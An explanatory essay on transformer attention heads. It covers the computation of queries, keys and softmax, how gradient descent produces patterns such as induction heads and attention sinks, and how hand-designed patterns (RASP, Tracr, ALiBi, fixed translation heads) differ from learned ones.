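# Attention head patterns as products of training rather than design

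## What an attention head computes and what training can change

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes sequences. These models read a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict, at each position, which token comes next. Components called attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each one before it, then draws information from each in proportion to its weight. A head's attention pattern on a text is the full table of these weights. To "attend to" a token just means to give it a large weight.

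Some attention patterns in trained models are easy to describe. Certain heads put most of their weight on the token just before the current one. Others attend to an earlier copy of the current token, or to the token that came after that copy. Many put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. These patterns come from training rather than from a programmer. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) stresses that induction heads, one of the kinds that use earlier copies, are regular heads that acquired a particular mechanism in standard training, not a modified type of head.

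### One head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and set out the computation that heads still perform. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the paper's standard model) that the model looks up in a table. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. It starts as the token's vector, and every layer of the network reads from it and adds to it. Attention layers, each made up of several heads, alternate with feed-forward layers (also known as MLPs). The feed-forward layers process each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

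Take a head at work on position i, and write xᵢ for the residual stream there. The head multiplies xᵢ by its query matrix, W_Q, to get a query. This is a shorter vector, 64 numbers long in the 2017 model, and it stands for what the position is looking for. The head also multiplies the vector xⱼ at each position j by its key matrix, W_K, to get a key of the same length, which is what position j can be found by. The dot product of a query and a key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing it by the square root of d, the length of the query, gives the score:

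score(i, j) = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) / √d

The division is meant to help training. If a query and a key each have d entries, all independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size is 8 when d is 64. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that with scores that large, small changes to the matrices would hardly alter the weights that softmax produces, which would give training little information about how to adjust the matrices.

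Before softmax comes the causal mask. The model has to predict the token at position i + 1 from the tokens up to position i, and in training the whole text is present at once, answer included. To stop the head from looking ahead, the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

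weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

A masked position gets a weight of exactly zero, since e to the power of minus infinity is zero. The other weights are positive and add up to one.

What remains is to fetch something. The head multiplies each xⱼ by its value matrix, W_V, to get a value, takes the weighted sum of the values, and multiplies that sum by an output matrix, W_O, which brings it back to the full length of 512. It adds the result to the residual stream at position i:

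output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) · xⱼ W_V W_O

Many models also rescale the vectors before each layer, and some add learned constants (biases) to the queries and keys. The formulas here leave both out.

The dot product of a query and a key does not by itself depend on how far apart the two tokens are, so designers have to supply information about order. Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a position encoding, a vector built from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. They chose waves because the encoding of a position k steps away is then a fixed linear function of the current one, which they expected would make it easy for a head to learn to attend by relative position. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results. Many later models instead use rotary encoding, which changes the query and key transformations according to position, so that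 position affects the scores without having to be present in the residual stream (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

### A worked example

Suppose a text has three tokens, the head is processing the third, and queries and keys have four entries. The query is (2, 0, 0, 0) and the keys are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The dot products are 4, 0 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 2, 0 and 0.

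Softmax computes e² ≈ 7.39, e⁰ = 1 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 9.39. The weights are therefore about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 (they sum to one before rounding). Without the division, the scores would have been 4, 0 and 0, and the same query and keys would have produced much more lopsided weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

Now let the values be the single numbers 10, 0 and −10. The weighted sum is 0.79 × 10 + 0.11 × 0 + 0.11 × (−10), or about 6.8. The first token contributes the most, but the third still lowers the sum by about 1.1.

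Scores of 12, 10 and 10 would have produced the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A single score therefore explains very little on its own. Kamath and colleagues say of their own method, which breaks scores down into interpretable parts, that explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it did not attend to the others, because positions compete. The weights always sum to one, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. If the three scores here were equal, each token would get a weight of a third.

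### Where a head looks and what it moves

The four matrices fall into two pairs. W_Q and W_K appear only in the scores, and only as the query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. W_V and W_O appear only in the output, as the value-output product W_V W_O. The query-key product determines where the head attends, and the value-output product determines what it moves from there. Software tends to obscure the second pairing because it usually joins the results of all the heads in a layer before applying one large output matrix. This is mathematically equivalent to applying each head's W_O separately and adding the results. McCormick (2025), in a commentary on the work of Elhage and colleagues, argues that the output matrix belongs with the values.

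Elhage and colleagues show that the split is principled with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with the patterns frozen at those values. If the model has only attention layers, the second run is linear, meaning that the scores it assigns to possible next tokens are a weighted sum of contributions from the input tokens. All the nonlinear dependence of one token on another is therefore in the patterns.

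Two heads can therefore share a pattern but produce different outputs. If the weights from the worked example stay the same and the values change to −10, 0 and 10, the output becomes −6.8 instead of 6.8.

Real models contain such pairs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model prefers it to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. Three heads in the last layers attend to the name "Mary" and raise its probability. Two others also attend to names but lower the probability of the name they attend to, so the attention patterns alone don't distinguish the two groups.

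People nevertheless look at the pattern rather than the value, because the pattern is easier to read. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes it as already legible, since anyone can plot it, whereas the value is a dense vector whose individual entries need not correspond to anything a person could name.

The separation is only partial, because both products read from the same residual stream and training adjusts both to reduce the same loss. In a model with several layers, the information an early head moves can also change a later head's queries and keys, and therefore where that head attends, an effect that induction heads depend on.

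### How training sets the numbers

In the 2017 model, each of a head's four matrices has 512 × 64 entries, so training must set about 131,000 numbers per head.

Training uses a corpus of text and a measure of error, the loss. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.49 gives a loss of 0.71. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the probability of a whole text as the product of its next-token probabilities. Lowering the loss therefore makes the training corpus more likely under the model. The loss does not measure attention directly, so a head's attention pattern lowers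 it only by improving the model's predictions.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each entry of each matrix it works out how the loss would change if that entry rose slightly, and then moves the entry a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

W ← W − λ · ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss and λ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practical optimisers refine this rule. Vaswani and colleagues, for example, used Adam, which adapts the step for each entry.

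Training needs starting values, so designers first fill the matrices with small random numbers, typically drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. A number called the seed determines these draws and often also the order of the training data. Changing only the seed gives a second training run with the same design and a different start.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saved dozens per model to see when particular heads formed. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output to find out what the model loses. The same study included more than 50,000 ablations of heads across 34 transformers. The replacement can be zero, an average over many texts, or the component's output on some other text. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps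 because later layers rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant, so they used averages instead.

### Three patterns in one sentence

The sentence about Mary and John is enough to show all three patterns, which differ in where a head puts most of its weight from the second "John".

A previous-token head puts its attention weight on the comma, the token immediately before the current one. A matching head compares tokens, and there are two main kinds. The duplicate-token head attends to the first "John", the earlier copy of the current token. The induction head attends to "went", the token that followed that copy. A third type of head attends to "When" because it comes first, and would attend to any other opening word in the same way. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

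Wang and colleagues identified the first two patterns in GPT-2 small. Counting layers and heads from zero, heads 2.2 (layer 2, head 2) and 4.11 attend to the previous token, 0.1 and 3.0 attend to earlier copies of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads. These labels also fit the heads' behavior outside sentences about names. On a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once, 2.2 and 4.11 put more attention on the previous token than any other heads in the model, and the other four heads ranked near the top on the measures for their own patterns.

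An induction head is normally useful on repeated text. Olsson and colleagues give the example of a passage that begins "The cat sat on the mat" and later repeats "The cat". The head then attends to "sat" and makes it more likely to come next. In the sentence about John, the same behavior would suggest "went", but the next word is "gave". Wang and colleagues found that later heads in this case use the induction heads' output mainly as a marker of where the first "John" appeared.

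*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) documents an attention sink at the first position in GPT-2-style models. Sinks are also very common in other models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models.

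GPT-2's designers gave all 144 of its heads the same form. They fixed some properties in advance and left others to training, roughly as follows.

| Part of the model | Designers fix | Training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and weights | The dot product, division by √d, softmax | Nothing |
| Visible positions | The causal mask | Nothing |
| Position encoding | The method, and the formula if there is one | The position vectors, where the design makes them learnable |
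| Heads | The number of layers, the heads per layer, the length of queries, keys and values | Every entry of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and any biases |
| Token vectors and feed-forward layers | Their sizes | Every entry |
| Training itself | The loss, the data, the optimiser, the distribution of starting weights | Nothing |

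## What it means to call an attention pattern learned or designed

An attention pattern depends on both the form of the head, which designers choose, and its parameter values, which training sets. Three terms help clarify what it means to call a pattern "learned" or "designed".

An imposed pattern is fixed by the architecture or written in by hand. A fitted pattern is one that training produced because it lowers the loss on the training data. A by-product is a pattern that training also produced, but that did not itself lower the loss.

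The simplest imposed pattern comes from the causal mask. Every head gives zero weight to later positions, whatever its matrices contain, and the first position gives itself a weight of one because it can attend to nothing else. A previous-token head is fitted if gradient descent strengthened its pattern because attending to the previous token improved the model's predictions. Now suppose that a head attends to a misleading token and training lowers that token's score. The weights must sum to one, so the other tokens all gain weight, including some whose values contribute nothing to the prediction. Their extra weight is a by-product, because the improvement came from attending less to the misleading token.

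An imposed pattern can be identified from the model's design. It is harder to tell a fitted pattern from a by-product, because they differ in why training produced them. Ablating a head in the finished model tests whether the model depends on it now, but later layers may have come to rely on a pattern that arose for some other reason. A better test is to block the pattern throughout training and compare the final loss, although the model may then learn a substitute that works equally well.

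### Patterns written by hand

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its "select" operation compares values at every pair of positions and returns a table of true and false entries, which serves as an attention pattern. For example, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` marks every position that holds the same token as the current one. This is a duplicate-token pattern, except that it also marks the current position. An "aggregate" operation then averages the values at the marked positions, much as a head does.

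RASP by itself describes a computation without supplying any weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a RASP program into a working transformer without training. The compiler builds the query-key product from each "select" and the value-output product from the matching "aggregate". It scores selected pairs 1 and unselected pairs 0, then multiplies the scores by 100 so that softmax divides the weight almost equally among the selected positions and leaves practically nothing for the rest.

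This causes a problem when a program selects no position, because the softmax weights must still sum to one. Lindner and colleagues therefore require a special token at the start of every text and can give it a score of ½, or 50 after the multiplication. If another token is selected, it scores 100 and the start token's weight is negligible. If none is, the start token's 50 competes only with zeros, so it takes nearly all the weight. Lindner and colleagues chose this handwritten attention sink for practical reasons, and they remark that trained models sometimes behave similarly. The same attention weights can therefore be designed in one model and learned in another, so the pattern alone is not enough to tell which happened.

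Compiled models are small, and Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. These models are useful mainly as test cases for interpretability tools, because the right explanation of each model is known in advance. Researchers still use them this way, for example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

Fixed patterns have also worked in larger models built for practical use. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, built on earlier findings that many heads in trained translation models attend by position. They studied the encoder, the half of a translation model that reads the source sentence. It has no causal mask, so its heads can also attend to later words. In each encoder layer, they replaced the attention patterns of seven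 of the eight heads with fixed tables. Three tables put all the weight on the current, previous or next token, and four spread it over a wider stretch of the sentence. They trained the value matrices, the eighth head and the decoder (the half that writes the translation) as usual.

Translation quality hardly changed for English–German. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, the standard model scored 25.0 and the fixed one 24.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. With small training sets of 90,000 to 159,000 sentences, the fixed patterns helped in all four language directions tested, with the largest gain in Vietnamese–English, from 26.2 to 29.2. Having fewer numbers to train does not explain these gains, because models with a single learnable head and no fixed ones did worse than the standard model. Fixing the eighth head as well made little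 difference to BLEU.

Raganato and colleagues also switched off one head at a time, across all encoder layers of the trained models. Removing the fixed previous-word head lowered the full-size English–German models' scores by about 3 points in both translation directions, while removing the learned head lowered them by less than 1. The learned head did help with ambiguous words. Without it, accuracy on one German–English test of word senses fell from 83.4% to 81.6%.

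The experiment supports the claim that people can set a useful positional pattern by hand once they know what it is. In this case, they knew because researchers had already found such patterns in trained models. The result therefore does not imply that learning attention patterns is a waste of effort. A positional table also cannot do what a matching head does, because the location of an earlier copy changes from text to text.

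More recent work freezes patterns partway through training. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, trained language models normally for half the run, then picked the 25% of heads whose patterns varied least between texts. They replaced each of these patterns with a fixed approximation of its average and continued training. This raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. Picking heads at random nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model. Training produced the values in the frozen patterns, but the researchers imposed those patterns for the second half of the run, so a pattern's origin can have more than one stage.

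### A fixed penalty inside a learned pattern

Designers can also impose a part of the score and leave the rest to training. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which replaces position encodings with a penalty for distance:

score(i, j) = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) / √d − m(i − j)

The slope m differs between heads, and training does not change it. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. If the query-key products are equal for all tokens, a token ten positions back gets e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the current token's weight in the head with slope 1/2, and about 96% in the head with slope 1/256.

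The penalty imposes a preference for nearby tokens but does not fix the finished pattern, because in theory a large enough query-key product can outweigh it. In *When Attention Goes Blind*, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) point out that computers round e to a sufficiently negative power down to exactly zero. A head with a steep slope therefore cannot attend beyond a certain distance unless the query-key product is exceptionally large. They calculate that, with query-key products set to zero, an average of more than a third of each head's weights have vanished in this way at position 2,048. Preventing the rounding left performance on standard benchmarks unchanged, so the lost weights may not matter much. Still, nobody planned this cut-off, so a design can impose a pattern that its designers did not intend. Rotary encoding has since become the usual choice.

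### The argument that the patterns are learned

The patterns in ordinary language models look quite different from these cases. The argument that they are learned runs as follows:

1. The loss depends on the predicted tokens, and attention weights do not appear in it.
2. A head with random starting weights shows none of the recognisable patterns.
3. With the architecture held fixed, different training data produce different patterns.
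4. Therefore, the patterns are results of fitting the model to its data.

Premise 1 means that two models with entirely different attention patterns have the same loss if they make the same predictions. Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for eight small tasks, such as reversing a sequence or counting how often each token occurs, and then trained transformers of the size that each program required. On every task, the best model reached about 96% accuracy or more. But the trained attention matched the handwritten program on only one task, a version of counting, and matched it in part on reversal. In the reversal model, the second-layer head attended to the opposite end of the sequence, as in the program. The program's first-layer head spreads its weight evenly to work out the sequence's length, but the trained one favoured the last position.

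The premise does not hold for all training, however. In a further experiment, Weiss and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised any difference between the model's attention patterns and those of the RASP program. On all three tasks, the models reached at least 99% accuracy with patterns similar to the program's. These patterns are best counted as imposed rather than fitted, even though gradient descent set the models' parameters, because people specified the patterns in advance. Ordinary next-token training has no such term, so the premise holds for the models at issue.

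Premise 2 is roughly right. Small random matrices produce scores close to zero, so an untrained head spreads its weight almost evenly. At position 100, each visible token gets about 0.01, with no preference for the previous token or for an earlier copy. The causal mask alone gives the first token an advantage, because every position can attend to it. Over a text of 100 tokens, the first token collects a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, while the last token collects 0.01. This falls well short of a sink, since even a distant position gives the first token no more weight than any other visible token.

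A more interesting challenge to premise 2 comes from Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*. They froze W_Q and W_K at their random starting values and trained the rest of the model. Induction heads still formed, and the model reached 97% accuracy on a retrieval task that transformers typically solve with such heads, compared with 100% for a standard model. When they instead froze the attention patterns at random, so that the patterns could not depend on the text, accuracy fell to 11%.

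A head can learn a pattern even if its query and key matrices never change, because its attention scores also depend on the residual stream. Training can change what the residual stream contains until even random matrices produce useful matches. Dong and colleagues conclude that the architecture has a built-in bias towards forming specialised circuits. The induction heads were still products of training, since they were absent before it, but one cannot locate a learned pattern in the query and key matrices alone.

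The best evidence for premise 3 concerns induction heads. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained one small architecture on many sets of artificial sequences. They generated the sequences from the token-pair statistics of a real corpus and varied the level of repetition between sets. Induction heads formed only where repetition was frequent and reliable enough. The premise is less secure for attention sinks because they appear in almost all language models, so differences between corpora explain less about whether a model has them.

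Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is slightly too strong. The premises show that training produced the patterns and, where premise 3 holds, that the data made a difference, but not that the patterns lowered the loss. A by-product can depend on the data too. In the example of the misleading token, different data would have made a different token misleading. Calling a pattern fitted requires further evidence that the model would have made worse predictions without it.

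### How much the architecture decides

The architecture may shape attention patterns more than this argument implies, and it does make some patterns impossible. Suppose a single head should attend equally to every token that meets condition A or condition B. The natural way to build this head is to add the scores for the two conditions. With Tracr's factor of 100, a token that meets one condition scores 100 and a token that meets both scores 200, so softmax gives the second token practically all the attention. Lindner and colleagues prove that, outside special cases, no choice of query-key product avoids this problem when the two conditions depend on separate parts of the residual stream. A model can avoid it only by combining the conditions in an earlier layer.

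Depth also limits what a transformer can learn. Weiss and colleagues' program for reversing a sequence needs two layers. Transformers trained on the task reached 99.9% accuracy with two layers and 23.1% with one.

The architecture can also influence which heads acquire a pattern. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) reports that 31–44% of heads in four sizes of BLOOM, a family of language models that uses ALiBi, put most of their weight on the first token. In the models with 16 heads per layer, these were concentrated in heads 9 to 15, counting from zero. Schallon attributes this to ALiBi's steepest distance penalties, but this seems to be a mistake, because the paper's own formula gives those heads the gentlest slopes. From 500 tokens away, the penalty for attending to the first token is about 2 in head 15 and about 354 in head 0. A likelier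 explanation is that gentle slopes let a head attend to the first token from far away, while steep slopes nearly prevent it.

This is a fairly good objection to any claim that data alone produce the patterns. Premise 3 has a counterpart, since changing the architecture while keeping the data can also change the patterns, as when a modified softmax removes the need for sinks. But the limits an architecture places on heads do not explain which of the possible patterns each head learns. The heads within one layer of GPT-2 small all have the same form and read the same residual stream. If one becomes an induction head and another does not, the difference has to come from their starting weights and how training changed them, not from the architecture.

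### Foresight, usefulness and function

Designers also choose the training data, and they increasingly know what to expect from it. Aoyama and colleagues give a formula that uses only the batch size and the length of the training texts to predict when induction heads will form. If a developer picks a corpus because it will produce induction heads, it is unclear whether those heads count as designed.

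If a developer intends training to produce attention patterns that depend on repeated text, those patterns are designed in one sense. They are still learned, because they form by improving predictions and would fail to form if the corpus contained too little repetition. Whether anyone intended a pattern is a separate question from how it came about. ALiBi's rounding cut-off, for example, is imposed by the design, though nobody intended it.

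Some of the detail in learned patterns is probably useless. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, freezing left a quarter of the heads unable to vary their patterns with the text, and perplexity rose by less than 1%. The rest of the model had half the training run to adjust, so the variation may have mattered more before the freeze than this figure suggests. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every feature of a trained pattern is there because it helped.

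A pattern that nobody designed may still have a function. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe sinks as a "byproduct of gradient descent rather than any explicit priors". They mean that nobody built sinks in, which leaves open whether sinks are fitted or by-products in the sense used here. They think sinks are useful because weight on the first token limits how much the heads mix information from the other tokens.

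Experiments by Barbero and colleagues suggest that the sink does something in the finished model. In Gemma 7B, a Google language model, a small change to one word affected the other positions much more once they had removed the special token at the start of the text. This is better evidence than their argument that something so widespread must be important, because nearly all such models use softmax, and a mere side effect of softmax would be widespread too. The experiments leave open whether training produced the sink because of this effect.

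In ordinary language models, recognisable attention patterns come from training, within limits set by the architecture, and nobody specifies them. Each pattern has to be examined separately to determine whether it is fitted or a by-product. There is strong evidence that induction heads are fitted, but it is unclear whether attention sinks are.

Learned attention patterns are not necessarily arbitrary. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes that short RASP programs define functions that are easy for a transformer to represent, so one might expect training to find such programs often. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from trained models, and often recovered simple ones from small transformers that had learned to handle inputs longer than those in their training data. This is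 compatible with the poor match between trained attention and the handwritten programs of Weiss and colleagues, because a task can have several simple solutions.

In a small case of this, Lindner and colleagues took a compiled program for sorting numbers, froze its weights and trained only a matrix that compressed the residual stream. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but it appeared to store each token's destination as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for every possible position.

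## How gradient descent turns random matrices into an attention pattern

An untrained head gives nearly equal weight to every token it can attend to. Backpropagating the loss through the head gives an exact rule for which of those weights gradient descent raises.

### From the loss to the scores

Write aᵢⱼ for the weight that position i gives to position j, sᵢⱼ for the score behind it, and vⱼ for the value at j. The weighted sum of the values, before the output matrix W_O, is

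oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to oᵢ. It points in the direction in which a small change to oᵢ would raise the loss fastest. It depends on everything computed after the head, including W_O, later layers and the final prediction.

A slightly larger aᵢⱼ adds a little more of vⱼ to oᵢ, so the loss changes at the rate

bᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ

If bᵢⱼ is negative, more of vⱼ would lower the loss. A low b therefore marks a useful value.

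The weights sum to one, so none of them can change alone. When sᵢⱼ rises by a small amount, aᵢⱼ rises by aᵢⱼ(1 − aᵢⱼ) times that amount, and every other weight aᵢₖ falls by aᵢⱼaᵢₖ times that amount. Multiplying each change by its b and adding up the results gives

∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ)

where b̄ᵢ = Σₖ aᵢₖbᵢₖ is the average of b over the visible positions, weighted by attention. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient. A score therefore rises when the value at that position would reduce the loss more than the mixture the head currently fetches. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same rule and call the difference from the average an advantage. A value can be useful and still lose weight, if the others are more useful.

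### One step by hand

Suppose a head gives each of three tokens a weight of 1/3, and b = (0.3, −0.6, 0.3). The average of b is zero, so the score gradients are (0.1, −0.2, 0.1).

One gradient descent step of size 1, taken directly on the scores, moves them from zero to (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1). Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, so the middle token's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.40. If b stays the same, a second step raises it to about 0.48.

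With these values of b, the gradient on the middle score is −0.9a(1 − a), where a is the middle token's weight. Its magnitude is largest at a = 0.5 and shrinks to about 0.009 at a = 0.99 or a = 0.01. A head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token therefore hardly changes, even if that token is the wrong one.

If b were (−0.6, −0.6, −0.6), every token would be useful, but every score gradient would be zero because the values would all be equally useful. A pattern can form only when some values are more useful than others.

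The difference may also come from a misleading token. With equal weights and b = (0.9, 0, 0), the score gradients are (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). One step lowers the first token's weight to 0.27 and, as a by-product, raises the other two to about 0.36, although their values do nothing for the prediction.

### From the scores to the matrices

Scores are not themselves parameters. Training can change them only through the matrices (and through the residual stream, which the matrices read). Write eᵢⱼ for the score gradient ∂L/∂sᵢⱼ. The chain rule then gives

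∂L/∂W_Q = (1/√d) Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ xᵢᵀ (xⱼW_K)

∂L/∂W_K = (1/√d) Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ xⱼᵀ (xᵢW_Q)

∂L/∂W_V = Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼᵀ gᵢ

The sums run over all pairs of positions i and j where i can attend to j, in all the texts of a training batch. Every position can attend to the first token, so that token receives contributions from the whole text.

Each term is an outer product, a table made by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another. For instance, the outer product of (1, 2) and (3, 0, 1) has the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). So every pair of positions adds one table to each matrix, scaled by eᵢⱼ or aᵢⱼ.

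*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses this form to describe weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors. Suppose the query-key product contains the term 5uᵀv, where u and v are vectors of length one. This term adds 5 to the dot product of the query and key when the query comes from u and the key from v, and adds nothing when the query comes from a vector perpendicular to u. One matrix can store many such pairs if the vectors are close to perpendicular, as random vectors with many entries usually are. With the 128 entries that Bietti and colleagues used, two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product of around 0.09.

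They also prove that gradient descent builds such memories in a simple case, where a single matrix maps input tokens to predictions and the token vectors stay fixed. Each step adds outer products of input and output vectors to the matrix. The amount added depends on the gap between the probability the model gives an output and how often that output follows the input, so each step strengthens the pairs the model underestimates and weakens those it overestimates.

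The residual stream at one position holds several things at once, such as a token and its position, but a second result of Bietti and colleagues shows that training can make a matrix store mostly what is relevant to the right answer. The gradient depends on averages over many examples, so whatever varies independently of the right answer tends to cancel. In their example, the input is a token vector plus the vector of a random position, and only the token matters for the answer. In the idealised case of unlimited data and vectors with very many dimensions, one gradient step produces a matrix that almost ignores the position.

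An outer product also affects pairs of tokens that did not contribute to it. If a step raises the score between one query and one key, it raises the score between any similar pair, whether or not the match helps. Later steps can undo this where it makes predictions worse, but the loss provides no gradient to undo it where predictions are unaffected. A head's behaviour on unusual text may therefore include much that no training example rewarded.

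### Why attention starts slowly

The gradients for W_Q and W_K each contain the other matrix as a factor. If both matrices are small, each gets only a small update, and if both are exactly zero, neither ever changes.

A toy example shows how an attention pattern can appear fairly suddenly even when the weights grow at a constant rate. Let W_Q and W_K be single numbers that both start at 0.01, and let each step add a tenth of each number to the other, so that both grow by 10% per step. Their product, which sets the scores, starts at 0.0001. It is still only about 0.01 after 24 steps, but reaches about 0.94 after another 24. Someone watching only the attention pattern would see almost no change in the first 24 steps, then a fairly sudden change in the next 24.

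Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analyse the same coupling in a one-layer transformer with very small starting weights. They expand the loss in powers of the starting scale and find that W_Q and W_K are absent from the leading term. The value matrix and the feed-forward layer therefore grow first, while the attention pattern stays nearly uniform. Once those matrices have roughly settled, W_Q and W_K follow

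dW_Q/dt = F W_K and dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q

where F is a fixed matrix that depends on the data and on what the other matrices have learned. The direction in which F is largest grows fastest and comes to dominate. If there is one such direction, both matrices approach a single outer product, apart from their overall size. In effect, the head begins by making one comparison between queries and keys.

Chen and Luo tested this on an artificial task and then on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a two-layer model. In both, W_Q and W_K stayed largely unchanged until the loss reached a plateau, and then quickly took on a simple structure. The WikiText result matters more because nobody designed that corpus to suit the theory. However, Chen and Luo deliberately chose small starting weights, and W_Q and W_K would start changing sooner with larger ones.

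The first pattern to emerge may not last. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied sequences in which the next token either repeats the current one or comes from a fixed distribution with one especially common token. The scores barely moved at first, then attention grew exponentially and focused on the common token. The token vectors then adjusted to the new pattern, which weakened the focus. Small differences among the rarer tokens later started another cycle. Experiments on WikiText and on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, showed similar stages. A head's preference for common words at an early checkpoint is therefore poor evidence of what it will do after training.

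### How routing and values shape each other

A head's attention weights and its values learn together. If a value could move freely, one step of gradient descent would change it by

vⱼ ← vⱼ − λ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ gᵢ

The positions that attend most to a token therefore have the most influence on its value. Suppose position i gives three tokens weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, gᵢ has length one, and λ is 0.1. Counting only position i's influence, b falls by 0.04 for the first token and by 0.03 for each of the other two. The first token's usefulness has increased the most, so its score rises at the next step, and position i gains still more influence on its value.

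Agarwal and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop and draw an analogy to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving the clusters towards their points. The loop has limits because many positions draw on the same value, and if their gradients point in opposite directions, the value settles somewhere between them. All the values also come from one shared matrix, so changing one changes others.

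The experiments are less convincing than the derivation. In the smallest experiment, five random input vectors had random labels, and the head's attention sharpened within about 100 steps. This confirms that the equations can produce a focused pattern. It also shows that a focused pattern need not reflect any regularity in the data, since this data had none.

The larger experiment used sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol repeated with probability 0.3. Agarwal and colleagues compared ordinary gradient descent with a version that trained the value matrix ten times faster. Over five seeds, the faster version matched the ordinary one's final loss after an average of 430 steps instead of 1,000, and ended with a loss of 1.97 against 2.06. But guessing all eight symbols with equal probability gives a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, so the ordinary version had barely learned anything. The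 researchers also did not test a run in which every matrix learned ten times faster, so the gain may come only from larger steps.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) gives better evidence that patterns and values develop together. In its artificial task, the next token depends on the previous 12 positions, which fall into three groups of unequal importance. A one-layer model with three heads can solve the task by having each head attend to one group. The heads began with uniform attention, and then all three shifted to the most important group. Later, one head shifted to the second group, and eventually another shifted to the third.

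At each stage, the full model's predictions were close to those of a model that could see only the groups learned so far. Yüksel and colleagues conclude that a model learns each pattern jointly with the mapping that uses it. A head that attended to the right group without a suitable value matrix would not have improved the predictions in this way.

In a simplified model, smaller starting weights in the attention matrices slowed learning, and with weights of exactly zero the model learned only the first pattern. Identical heads receive identical gradients, so they can never learn different patterns. Random starting weights contain no useful pattern, but they differ slightly from head to head, which allows the heads to specialize.

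### Which matrices learn first

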